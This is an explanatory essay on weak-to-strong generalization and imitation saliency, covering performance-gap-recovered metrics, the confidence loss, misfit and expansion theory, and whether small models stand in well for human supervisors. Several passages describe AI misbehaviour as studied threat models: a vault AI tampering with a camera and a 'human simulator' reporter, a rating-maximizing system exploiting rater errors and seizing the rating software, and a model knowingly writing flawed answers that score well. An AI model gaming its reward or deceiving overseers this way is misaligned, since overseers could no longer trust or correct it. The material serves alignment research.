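# Imitation saliency: how easily a strong model copies its supervisor's errors, and which weak supervisor best stands in for humans

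## Using a weak model to stand in for human supervisors

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine-learning model is trained on a less capable supervisor's labels and outperforms that supervisor. It matters to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because people may become the less capable supervisor. The standard experiment uses a small language model in place of the human. One reason to distrust this substitution is imitation saliency, which is how easily a strong model copies its supervisor's errors. Human mistakes may be easier for a strong model to predict, and so easier to copy, than a small model's mistakes.

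### When people cannot judge the work

Developers steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the first model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This depends on people's ability to tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), a paper from OpenAI, describes a hypothetical model that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No reviewer could reliably tell whether such code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

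Work on that scale now exists. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Several checking programs confirmed it within a day, but mathematicians have struggled to follow the argument themselves, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. No comparable checker exists for whether a program matches what its user had in mind, or whether a long piece of advice is honest.

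People also misjudge much smaller things. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers to hard questions, or its computer programs, were correct. RLHF made the models more convincing without making them more accurate. The rate at which judges approved wrong answers (the false positive rate) rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs. The judges' errors shifted toward approval even though they were only short of time, which is a milder handicap than being unable to understand the work.

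Supervision on tasks beyond human judgment is hard to study directly, because nobody has the correct answers needed to test whether a model has learned to do better than its human supervisors. Burns and colleagues complained that earlier research had either stayed with theory and toy problems or studied people supervising models they could still judge well.

### The experiment and its score

The researchers got around this difficulty by using a weak model in place of human supervisors. The weak model supervised a strong one on tasks with known correct answers, which the researchers kept from the strong model until the test.

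SciQ, a collection of science questions, was one of the 22 language datasets the researchers used. Each item pairs a question with a candidate answer, and the model must judge whether the answer is right. The researchers split the items in half. They took a small pretrained model, which had already learned from a large body of text, and finetuned it, or trained it further, on the first half with correct labels. This model, the weak supervisor, then labelled the second half by giving each item a probability of being correct, and it got some wrong. Next, the researchers finetuned a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the second half using only the supervisor's labels. Finally, they finetuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. That copy's performance is the strong ceiling, a rough measure of the large model's full ability on the task. The researchers evaluated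 all three models on the same test.

A single number summarises the outcome, the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of the test questions right, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 20 points, the student has closed 10 of them, and the PGR is 0.5. At a PGR of 1 the faulty labels would have done as much good as correct ones. (Since PGR is a ratio, it hides the size of the gap. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, a single point of improvement also earns 0.5.)

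If the student copies its supervisor perfectly on a test of 100 questions, it gets the same 60 right and the same 40 wrong. Its score is 60%, so the numerator of the PGR is 60 − 60 and the PGR is 0. But a PGR of 0 doesn't prove that the student copied, because a student that corrected ten of the supervisor's errors and made ten new ones would also score 60%. Measuring copying therefore also requires student-supervisor agreement, the share of test questions on which the two give the same answer.

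Burns and colleagues ran this procedure on models from the GPT-4 family, with the largest student using roughly ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest supervisor. Students beat their supervisors in almost every case. On the language tasks, a GPT-4 student with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 (a model from 2019) typically recovered about half the gap. Results on chess puzzles were mixed, with a PGR near zero for the smallest supervisors and above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. On reward modeling, which means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, students usually recovered only about 10%. This is worrying because reward modeling is the step of RLHF that uses human judgment. The researchers concluded that RLHF without new techniques would probably scale poorly to models beyond human ability. They also thought the language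 results might overstate how well the method works, since the pretraining text very likely contained questions similar to the test questions.

### Naive finetuning and the confidence loss

Those figures come from naive finetuning, in which the student trains on the weak labels with ordinary cross-entropy loss, a penalty that grows as the student's predicted probability moves away from the label. The loss treats right and wrong labels alike, so the student minimizes it by copying the supervisor perfectly, including its errors. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, this training should produce such a copy, with a PGR of 0. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore depends on the student fitting the weak labels imperfectly, in a way that makes it more accurate than its supervisor.

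The usual explanation for why a strong student can outperform its weak supervisor is that it learned most of what it needs in pretraining, so labels that are right more often than wrong are enough to point it at the task. The research group EleutherAI offers a Bayesian explanation. In this account, the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's heuristics than for the truth, because they fit those heuristics exactly. But the student starts with a much higher prior on the truth, and a modest amount of data does not overturn it. In EleutherAI's experiment, a student with eight billion parameters beat a supervisor with half a billion on all 21 datasets that left room for improvement.

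If the student's prior is doing the useful work, one might try giving it more weight. This is the idea behind the confidence loss, the correction that worked best for Burns and colleagues on language tasks. It adds a term that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f(x)$ is the student's probability that the answer is "yes", $f_w(x)$ is the supervisor's, $\hat f(x)$ is the student's prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and CE is cross-entropy. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the student's own predictions count in training; at $\alpha = 0$ the formula is naive finetuning. Using both terms is equivalent to ordinary training on a blended label, $(1-\alpha) f_w(x) + \alpha \hat f(x)$.

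Suppose the supervisor gives an item a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.9. Naive finetuning pulls the student toward 0.3, a "no". With $\alpha = 0.5$ the blended label is 0.65, and with $\alpha = 0.75$, the value the researchers used for their largest students, it is 0.825, so the student keeps its "yes" in both cases. Two details limit how strongly the student reinforces its own answers. The researchers raised $\alpha$ gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the student had some time to learn the task from the weak labels. They also chose the cut-off for rounding so that exactly half of each batch came out as "yes", which suits datasets with equal numbers of each answer but would be hard to apply to open-ended tasks.

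With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median performance gap recovered (PGR) on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%, mainly by making the student copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. For smaller students, it was slightly worse than training without it. EleutherAI found that it did better than plain cross-entropy on 16 of 21 datasets, but the difference was not statistically significant. The original paper's curves also show little effect at the model sizes EleutherAI tested.

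The method reinforces the answers the student already tends toward, so it helps only where those answers are correct. On some questions, a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing might tend toward what a person would say rather than the correct answer.

### The human simulator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gave that possibility its name and its standard illustration. An AI system runs a vault that protects a diamond. It chooses its actions by predicting what the vault's camera will show, and its owners approve the plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans keep the diamond safe, while others lose it and tamper with the camera so that the picture still shows it on its pedestal. To predict that picture correctly, the system must have represented the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations,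 but the owners see only the picture and don't know about the tampering.

So the owners train an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They show people simple episodes and use their answers as labels. This training could produce two quite different reporters. The direct translator puts what the system has inferred about the vault into human terms, so it answers no if the diamond is gone. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that answer, which is yes when a tampered camera still shows the diamond.

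If people label every episode correctly, the two reporters behave identically in training and the labels cannot distinguish them. A single labeling mistake favors the human simulator, which reproduces the wrong label without penalty, while the direct translator is penalized for giving the true answer. As Christiano and colleagues put it, learning the direct translator requires labels with no systematic error, because the simulator can copy any error that follows a pattern.

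They thought bad labels were a less fundamental problem than the choice between the two reporters, which even perfect labels leave open and which they judged harder to fix. They also thought a training method with a built-in bias toward the honest reporter would tolerate a few mistakes. If it needed only 10,000 examples to learn honest reporting, it could tolerate an error rate well below one in 10,000. Their other suggestions included penalising an answer only where a person is confident that it is wrong, and training an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken. It is unclear whether error rates in human labels on very hard tasks could ever be that low. The people in the timed study above made errors far more often.

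In the weak-to-strong experiment, a human simulator corresponds to a student that has learned to imitate its supervisor perfectly, which gives a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues treated imitation of the weak supervisor as an experimental version of the same failure. But their students had to imitate a small language model. A GPT-2-sized network makes its own kinds of errors, and there is no particular reason to expect a large model to have learned them from pretraining on human text.

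The small model is still a convenient stand-in because the experiment needs no human participants, runs quickly, and works with any two models and any task that has an answer key. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls weak-to-strong generalization a "workhorse" for research on imperfect supervision. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which the weak model "stands in for humans". Two researchers spent a week tuning known methods on a pair of small open models and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five more days, reached 0.97. One of the successful methods estimates where the weak supervisor tends to err and corrects its labels accordingly. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production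 training system, it improved the result by only half a point, which is within the noise. They attributed this to how they had elicited the larger model's own preferences, and suspected that a better technique would do more. Still, the results of a method that learns one supervisor's habits depend on the choice of supervisor.

Burns and colleagues had doubts from the start about using a small model in place of a human supervisor, and proposed checking the substitution by having third-graders supervise the strongest models available. If a strong student copies a person's errors more easily than a small model's, a high PGR in the laboratory could be due more to the choice of supervisor than to the method.

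## What imitation saliency means and how the worry is argued

Burns and colleagues called this problem imitation saliency and listed it first among the differences between their experiment and the situation it represents. They expected future models to have "salient representations of human behaviors", but the strong models in the experiment may never have learned the features needed to imitate a small model.

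The researchers named the mismatch without saying how to measure it, and they listed a good definition of "salience" among their open questions. As a working definition, imitation saliency is high when the features needed to predict the supervisor's labels, including its errors, are readily available to the student before it trains on those labels. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as the length of an answer or its confident tone. The same supervisor can be easier for some students to predict than for others. Burns and colleagues conjectured that if two strong models do a task equally well, the one that better imitates the weak labels will generalize worse under naive finetuning.

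Which features an image classifier relies on depends on how "available" they are, meaning how easily the network can pick them up, as well as on how well they predict the labels. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) describes networks that learned to classify birds from images in which the background also hinted at the answer. Networks trained on images with larger birds relied mainly on the bird, and those trained on smaller birds relied mainly on the background. How well the background predicted the class explained only part of the difference. Pretraining also affected which feature the networks relied on, apparently because it changed which features were easy to use.

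### What the term leaves out

A systematic error follows a regular pattern in the inputs, but a student can imitate the error only if that student can detect the pattern. For example, a supervisor might answer wrongly whenever a cryptographic hash of the question (a scrambled number computed from its text) is divisible by four. This rule has no exceptions, but no language model could realistically learn it from examples, so the errors would look random to the student. A supervisor that approves every long answer also makes systematic errors, but these are imitable because any language model can detect length.

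Imitation saliency affects what a student fits with the data it gets. It is separate from capacity, which limits what the student could fit even with unlimited data. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, even though the larger students had more capacity, trained on the same objective, and were not stopped early. The researchers suggested that pretrained models have a hard time fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when finetuning data are limited.

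The true task can also be more or less salient to the student. One possible measure is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a network's internal activations while the network stays fixed. With correct labels, probes reached 72% accuracy on average across a subset of Burns and colleagues' language tasks, against 82% for finetuning the whole network, so much of the information needed for the tasks was easy to read from the activations. To make reward modeling more salient, the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of chatbot conversations, with people's preferences between the replies removed. This raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

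At the other extreme, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a task built to have no salience. The "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. A method that gave the model no labels did no better than guessing. A language model can easily tell whether a poem mentions the sun, but that has nothing to do with its notion of a good poem. A strong student might find the true task salient and also find its supervisor's mistakes easy to predict, so the two need to be measured separately.

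Burns and colleagues treat pretraining leakage, the overlap between pretraining text and test questions, as a separate flaw. Answers that appeared in the student's pretraining text may be easier to elicit than knowledge no human has written down. Leakage would therefore raise the PGR in today's experiments by making correct answers easier to elicit. Low imitation saliency would also raise it, because the supervisor's errors are harder for the student to copy.

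The researchers tested whether weak-to-strong generalization occurs without leakage by using AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, to supervise two vision models that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time and its students were right 60.7% and 64.2% of the time, for PGRs of about 58% and 42% respectively. Leakage therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The worry about imitation remains, because these vision models also had no particular reason to have learned AlexNet's mistakes.

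### Two supervisors who are each right 70% of the time

Two hypothetical supervisors label a large set of yes-or-no questions, half of which have the true answer yes. Both supervisors are right 70% of the time. One knows every answer but flips 30% of its labels at random. The other is wrong on every question that has some feature F, for example "there is a popular myth about this", and right on all the others. F occurs in 30% of the questions whose true answer is yes and 30% of those whose true answer is no.

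Now suppose the student can work out the true answer and can also detect F. With the random supervisor, the label matches the true answer 70% of the time whether or not F is present. The student minimizes its cross-entropy by giving the true answer a probability of 0.7, which leaves an average loss of

$$-0.7\ln 0.7 - 0.3\ln 0.3 \approx 0.61$$

per question. It cannot do better, because nothing in the question predicts the flips. But when it has to choose an answer it picks the more probable one, which is always true, and scores 100%.

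With the supervisor that errs on F, the student can reduce its loss to zero by giving the false answer when F is present and the true answer when it is absent. It then scores 70%, the same as its supervisor. A student that could not detect F could not predict these errors, so it would assign the true answer a probability of 0.7 and score 100%.

| Supervisor | Can the student detect F? | Lowest average loss | Agreement with supervisor | Accuracy | PGR |
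|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flips labels at random | Yes | 0.61 | 70% | 100% | 1 |
| Wrong whenever F is present | Yes | 0 | 100% | 70% | 0 |
| Wrong whenever F is present | No | 0.61 | 70% | 100% | 1 |

The supervisor's accuracy is the same in every row, so it cannot explain the results. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves more generally that, for students that learn linearly, a supervisor's value depends on which of its errors the student can represent.

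These are extreme cases, with enough training for the student to reach the lowest possible loss. Suppose instead that the student needs 500 labels to recognize the task and 10,000 to pick up F. After 2,000 labels it would be accurate, and after 20,000 it would copy. Something like this happened in Burns and colleagues' reward-modeling experiments. When the student was far larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had gone through the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points there, and by about 15 on the language tasks. (Nobody could do this in practice, since finding the best moment takes correct labels.)

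### The argument

The worry about small-model supervisors can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Naive finetuning rewards the student for predicting its supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones.
2. Human errors are regular enough to predict.
3. A model that has learned from a vast amount of human text already represents the patterns behind those errors.
4. The same model does not represent a small model's errors in this way.
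5. Therefore a strong student will copy human errors more readily than a small model's, and experiments with small supervisors overstate how well students would generalize from human labels.

Burns and colleagues write that the difference "may inflate" present results, based mainly on what models learn in pretraining. People in AI safety had already used the claim that human errors are regular to argue for a much worse outcome than a low PGR.

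Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made that argument in item 20 of *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. He writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The theory that best predicts their ratings will therefore include these errors, and will correctly predict a high score for a bad output that fools the raters. He thinks a system that learned the ratings perfectly and then maximized them perfectly would kill the people who gave them. In his view, a better learner would have the same problem, because the errors are in the ratings themselves.

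Yudkowsky's claim concerns a perfect learner, whereas imitation saliency concerns how quickly a real learner comes to predict its supervisor's errors. The student in a weak-to-strong experiment answers a fixed set of questions, and if it copies its supervisor perfectly, it does as badly as the supervisor. Yudkowsky's system instead chooses its own outputs to earn high ratings, so it can look for cases where raters go wrong. Those cases may be far more common among its outputs than they were in the training data.

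Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, who both write about AI alignment, discuss the item in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023). Tyre asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction should be catastrophic, rather than just losing people some value where it is wrong. Wentworth replies that the word "bias" misleadingly suggests the data are nearly right. An approximation that was nearly right everywhere would be fine, but he thinks human ratings are wildly wrong in many situations. One of his examples is a day at a theme park, where queuing takes up 95% of the time but only about 30% of his memory of the day.

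Wentworth then distinguishes having a concept from pursuing it. He expects a capable AI to form a roughly human concept of happiness without labels, and also to learn to predict the ratings. Whenever high ratings and happiness conflict in training, pursuing ratings earns more reward, so training favors a system that pursues ratings. Once deployed, such a system might take over the rating software and fill its database with approvals. Wentworth concedes that Yudkowsky's item doesn't establish all of this. The item assumes a system that already maximizes ratings, so on its own it is compatible with training on labeled examples working.

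Tyre doubts that training would go this way from the start. Early on, the system has no detailed model of how people produce ratings, and it might first learn a simpler lesson, such as "don't hurt people". Wentworth answers that a generally intelligent system would rely less on such early habits and more on explicit models and search, though he calls this a very rough claim. Tyre eventually accepts the argument as a good guess about a future that will probably be strange in other ways.

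This part of their exchange bears most directly on imitation saliency, because Tyre's hope depends on the system developing a model of its raters late. A language model has read millions of people's opinions before it receives its first rating, so it may have much of such a model from the beginning. It has also read a great deal about not hurting people, and it isn't obvious whether that or the model of the raters would shape the system first.

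Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* (2025) states the problem more precisely and without assuming Yudkowsky's perfect learner. Let $R$ be the reward a model actually receives, such as a reward for answers that people judge correct, and let $R^*$ be the reward for answers that really are correct. If the model can predict the difference, $R - R^*$, then training on $R$ may teach it to exploit the errors. Anthropic compares the model to a student who is more intelligent than the teacher and learns to write answers that get high marks, even when the student knows they are flawed. In the example above, $R$ and $R^*$ differ only on questions with F, so a model that detects F can predict exactly where the errors are. Anthropic adds that the difference may not matter for training in some cases, and proposes testbeds for studying the problem.

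### Whether biased labels cost more than a little accuracy

Neural networks can tolerate many wrong labels. Simplicia, the optimist in Zack M. Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), raises this against the pessimist, Doomimir. She points out that a network can learn to read handwritten digits from data with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is at least slightly more common than the most common wrong one. She asks why biased human ratings wouldn't likewise cause a small loss of performance "rather than ... death".

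A network can learn the digits from mostly noisy labels because the correct label is still the most common one. If the twenty noisy labels are spread evenly over the ten digits, each digit gets two, and the correct digit gets a third from the correct label. Biased labels can make a wrong answer the most common. The supervisor that errs on F is right on 70% of all questions but wrong on every question with F, so the most common label on those questions is always wrong. Similarly, if people misread a certain style of 1 as a 7 more than half the time, collecting more of their labels would only make the network more confident that it was a 7. The network would still answer 1 if they misread it a fifth of the time.

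Biased labels do limited damage to a student that only answers questions. If most people are wrong on 3% of the questions, a student that learns to give the most common human answer loses three points of accuracy, so Simplicia's forecast of a small performance loss seems right for this case. But a small loss doesn't show that weak-to-strong generalization has succeeded, because a student that copies all its supervisor's errors has a PGR of 0 whether the supervisor is wrong 30% of the time or 3%.

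The limit also disappears when a system searches for outputs that score well. In the discussion under the dialogue, Davis cites an example from Paul Christiano, one of the researchers behind the human simulator. A model that labels videos by predicting what a person would say might label a video "apple" if it shows only a written offer of $100 for that label. Hardly any ordinary video contains such an offer, but a search for the video most likely to be labeled "apple" could find one. A model that worked from what apples look like would not have this weakness. Davis thinks that which kind of model training produces is an empirical question, and that arguments about perfect learners don't settle it. That seems right, and the same goes for how readily a student copies human errors.

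People may make regular errors even on work that is completely beyond them. When they cannot judge the substance of an answer, they can still react to its length or tone, and in the timed RLHF study the judges' mistakes shifted toward approval rather than being random. If people only guessed, their errors would be random and therefore harmless.

### Using predictable errors to correct the labels

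A student that can predict its supervisor's errors might use this ability to ignore them. Suppose a model learns that flattery raises people's ratings. It has probably also learned that people dislike being manipulated, so it could treat the higher ratings as a mistake and aim for what the raters would want on reflection. On this view, a student benefits from predicting human errors well, because it can only correct for biases it has detected.

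Naive finetuning doesn't reward the student for correcting its supervisor's errors. Even if the student knows its supervisor is wrong on every question with F, it gets a lower loss by giving the wrong label. The labels also fit two explanations equally well. Either the supervisor errs whenever F is present, or the supervisor is right and the student has misunderstood those questions. The student's pretraining may make one explanation far more plausible, but the training objective rewards the same output under both.

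Correction therefore requires some change to the training. Anthropic is interested in techniques that would use the model itself to build a reward closer to $R^*$ than the one people can supply directly. In this artificial example, even one trustworthy label on a question with F would show which account was right. But real errors would require more such labels, and they are scarce on the tasks where people need this kind of help. The label-correcting method from the automated research project described earlier added almost nothing in production training.

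Some evidence suggests that a student's activations still carry information about the correct answers after it has trained on faulty labels. Burns and colleagues finetuned models on weak labels, then used correct labels to train a linear probe on the models' activations. The probe reached 78% accuracy, up from 72% before the finetuning. Training on the faulty labels had made the correct answers easier to recover from the activations, though recovering them this way required correct labels. The students' own answers were noticeably less accurate than the probe's.

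As a student gets better at predicting its supervisor's errors, its performance could therefore get worse before it improves. A student that cannot predict the errors treats them as noise, and one with a good correction method can remove them. A student between these two predicts the errors well, but its training gives it no incentive to do anything except repeat them. Naive finetuning on human labels could leave a strong model in that position.

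### When the truth is easier to learn

The third premise, that models represent human errors, does not by itself imply that models will copy those errors. A student may know what most people believe and still find the correct answer easier to learn from the labels. EleutherAI's Bayesian account offers a way to quantify this. In it, the student starts with a prior that favors the truth, and the labels gradually weaken that prior.

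In the example with F, copying predicts every label perfectly, while the truth with 30% random errors leaves a loss of 0.61 per label. For an ideal Bayesian learner, each label therefore shifts the balance toward copying by 0.61 on a natural-log scale. The number of labels needed to bring the two explanations level is about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln(\text{prior odds of truth over copying})}{0.61}$$

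If the student starts out thinking the truth a million times more likely, the logarithm is 13.8 and 23 labels are enough. If the errors are so unfamiliar that the logarithm is 1,000, about 1,600 labels are needed. On this reading, high imitation saliency means the odds against copying start out low. Real finetuning isn't ideal Bayesian learning, and human errors aren't perfectly regular, so the numbers are only illustrative. But they show that a student can end up copying errors even when the truth is much easier to learn, if the errors are regular enough and there are plenty of labels.

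The datasets that researchers use may also make the truth unusually easy to elicit. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that datasets for testing methods of eliciting a model's knowledge often contain no feature more salient than truthfulness. They built datasets that did contain one, and none of the techniques they tried performed reliably. Those techniques used either no labels or correct labels on easy questions, so the result does not directly show what happens with faulty human labels. But it suggests that a model's preference for the truth can depend on what other features the data contain, and what people tend to believe could be a feature that the model follows instead.

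### Whether a small model's errors are really unfamiliar

The argument's conclusion is a comparison, so it also depends on the fourth premise. Small language models learn from human text too, and some of their mistakes may be common human ones. Others may come from shallow cues that a larger model can easily detect, such as a word shared by the question and the answer. Burns and colleagues found that agreement between student and supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is possible only if the student shares some of the supervisor's errors. A large model can therefore learn some of a small model's errors, but the argument only requires that a small model's errors be harder to predict than a person's.

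Shared errors are a rough guide to copying, since two models can fail on the same question because it is hard. Suppose a supervisor gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and its student repeats 28 of those errors. Another copy of the student, trained on correct labels, might still get 15 of those 28 questions wrong. Copying would then be needed to explain only the other 13.

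## Why the kind of error matters as much as the number of errors

A strong student inherits some of its supervisor's errors and filters out the rest. In the simplest mathematical version of weak-to-strong generalization, the errors divide exactly into these two parts. The supervisor in this version gives numerical scores instead of yes-or-no answers, and performance is measured by mean squared error, the average squared difference between a score and the true one.

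### Inherited and filtered error

Suppose a supervisor scores a large set of answers, each with three properties coded as +1 or −1. The answer is correct or incorrect ($q$), it is long or short ($u$), and a cryptographic hash of its text is even or odd ($v$). Half of the answers have each property, and the properties are independent. The true score is just $q$, but the supervisor's score is

$$g = q + a\,u + b\,v$$

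The supervisor's error on an answer is therefore $au + bv$. Its square is $a^2u^2 + 2ab\,uv + b^2v^2$. Since $u^2$ and $v^2$ always equal 1, and $uv$ is +1 as often as −1, the middle term averages to zero and the supervisor's mean squared error is $a^2 + b^2$.

The student can detect whether an answer is correct and whether it is long, but it cannot detect the hash. It gives the score $cq + du$, and training chooses $c$ and $d$ to bring this as close as possible to the supervisor's score. By the same algebra, the mean squared distance between the two is

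$$(1-c)^2 + (a-d)^2 + b^2$$

This is smallest when $c = 1$ and $d = a$. The student cannot reduce $b^2$, because no combination of correctness and length predicts the hash. Its final score is $q + au$, which includes all of the length error and none of the hash error, so its mean squared error is $a^2$.

Suppose two supervisors are equally inaccurate, each with a total squared error of 5. If the first has $a = 1$ and $b = 2$, the inherited part is 1 and the filtered part is 4, so its student's error is 1. If the second has $a = 2$ and $b = 1$, the inherited part is 4 and the filtered part is 1, so its student's error is 4. A student trained on correct scores would have no error, so the PGR, calculated on squared error, is 0.8 with the first supervisor and 0.2 with the second.

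The example assumes that the student can represent the truth. If it can't, it has some error $A$ even with correct labels, and Li and Cai show that

$$\text{student's error} = A + \text{inherited error}$$

With $A = 2$ and the same supervisors, the student's error is 3 or 6. When it is 6, using the supervisor directly would be better, since the supervisor's error is only 5. The student improves on its supervisor only if it filters out more than $A$ of the supervisor's error.

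Inherited error is the squared-error counterpart of an imitable error. When a person and a small model are equally accurate, the small model is the better teacher if less of its error falls on features the student can detect.

### Misfit

The filtered error also shows up as disagreement. In the example above, the trained student differs from its supervisor by exactly $bv$, so the mean squared difference between them is $b^2$, which is also the student's improvement. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this difference the misfit. They proved that, under certain conditions, the student improves on its supervisor by at least the misfit:

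$$\text{supervisor's error} \;\ge\; \text{student's error} + \text{misfit}$$

The proof uses a triangle whose corners are the truth, the supervisor and the trained student. Each point represents a way of scoring the answers, and the squared distance between two points is the mean squared difference between their scores. Training moves the student to the point nearest the supervisor that it can reach. If the angle at the student were less than 90 degrees, a small step toward the truth would bring the student closer to the supervisor, which is impossible because the student is already at the nearest point it can reach. The angle must therefore be at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows from Pythagoras's theorem.

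The argument needs three conditions. The truth must be among the scoring rules the student can learn. The set of those rules must be convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two of its members, or the small step might be impossible. The student must also find the best fit to the supervisor's scores over all possible inputs. A linear layer trained on top of a frozen network satisfies convexity, but a network whose weights all change generally does not.

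Under these conditions, every time the student disagrees with its supervisor, it improves on the supervisor's answer. It can't correct ten errors and introduce ten new ones, which was possible in the earlier example of a student with a PGR of 0.

Charikar and colleagues tested the relation on artificial data and on predicting properties of molecules, and in most of their plots the improvement roughly equalled the misfit. To choose between students trained by different supervisors, they proposed taking the one with the smallest difference between its supervisor's error and the misfit. On a dataset of how readily molecules dissolve in fat, this rule picked the best of eight students. The inequality held only approximately there, as the chosen student's error was 1.07, above its limit of about 0.90, and the other seven also exceeded their limits. The researchers' second theorem adds error terms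 for students that cannot quite represent the truth or that see limited data.

Disagreement can also mean that the student is less accurate than its supervisor. When the researchers instead had the model with the better representation supervise the one with the worse, the disagreement between the two matched the accuracy the student lost. After they cut the pretraining data sharply, a two-layer network learned a better representation than an eight-layer one, and the eight-layer student did worse than its two-layer supervisor.

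### Errors that look like correct answers

In ordinary classification, a student might be able to fit any individual wrong label, but only by getting similar examples wrong as well. Analyses based on squared error and linear layers leave this out. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) bases its account on it.

The supervisor was a crude rule for judging film reviews. It called a review positive if the word "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative in the reverse case, and otherwise gave no label. It therefore mislabeled a complaint about an "incredible waste of time" as positive. A student that only counts words could copy the rule perfectly by giving weight to only those two words. The student in the experiment instead classified reviews from a pretrained network's summary of their meaning. There, a complaint about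 an incredible waste of time is close to one about a horrible waste of time, which the rule labels correctly. To copy the error, the student would have to treat these similar complaints differently.

The theory makes this precise with a condition called expansion. Two reviews are neighbors if, for example, one is a paraphrase of the other. Consider only reviews with the same true answer, and separate those the supervisor labels correctly from those it labels wrongly. Expansion with constant $c$ holds if any sufficiently large group of the correctly labeled reviews has neighbors among the wrongly labeled ones, and the share of wrongly labeled reviews it reaches is more than $c$ times its own share of the correctly labeled ones. With $c = 0.85$, a group containing half of the correctly labeled reviews would have neighbors among more than 42% of the wrongly labeled ones. (The condition need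 only hold for groups that some possible student would get right.)

A student that gives neighbors the same answer will then carry correct answers over to the supervisor's mistakes. If it always does so, and the supervisor is wrong on a fraction $r$ of these reviews, the theorem gives

$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; d + r\,(1 - 1.5\,c)$$

where $d$ is how often the student disagrees with the supervisor's labels. The theorem requires $r$ to be below one half and $d$ to be fairly small. A more general version adds a penalty for reviews on which the student is inconsistent with its neighbors.

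| True answer | Supervisor's error | Measured $c$ | Student's disagreement | Limit from the formula | Student's error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Negative | 11% | 0.85 | 12% | 9% | 4% |
| Positive | 33% | 0.50 | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the supervisor's errors on negative reviews, where expansion was strong. On positive reviews, expansion was weaker and the student did slightly worse than the supervisor. Lang and colleagues report the worst of five training runs. A tighter version of their theorem lowers the limit for negative reviews to 5%. This is one dataset with one artificial supervisor, but it shows that a student can correct one group of errors and keep another.

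Expansion also explains why errors that cover a whole topic are hard to correct. The supervisor in the earlier example is wrong whenever a question involves a popular myth. Rewording such a question usually gives another question about the myth, which the supervisor also gets wrong. The wrongly labeled questions therefore have almost no correctly labeled neighbors, and $c$ is close to 0. For a student that copies every label, $d = 0$, and the formula's upper bound on its error is 30%, the same as the supervisor's error rate.

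This is hard to apply to human supervisors, partly because measuring expansion requires knowing which labels are wrong. Researchers can tell for film reviews, but not for work that people can't judge.

### Choosing between supervisors

If a student inherits only some errors, the most accurate supervisor is not necessarily the best teacher. A supervisor with an error of 10 is better than one with an error of 1 if the student filters out 9.9 of the first error but inherits all of the second. Li and Cai proved that a supervisor's total error puts almost no constraint on how well the student does. When the student can represent the truth, a supervisor with an error of 5 could produce a student with any error from 0 to 5. With several supervisors, even knowing how large their errors are and how much they overlap is not enough to determine the student's error.

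One might hope to find the better supervisor without correct labels by training a student on each and comparing what they do on a great deal of unlabeled data. Li and Cai constructed a small example in which this fails. Every input again has three independent properties coded as +1 or −1, this time called $u$, $z$ and $v$, and the student can detect $u$ and $z$ but not $v$. The two supervisors give the scores

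$$g_1 = 2u + z + v \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_2 = -2u + z - v$$

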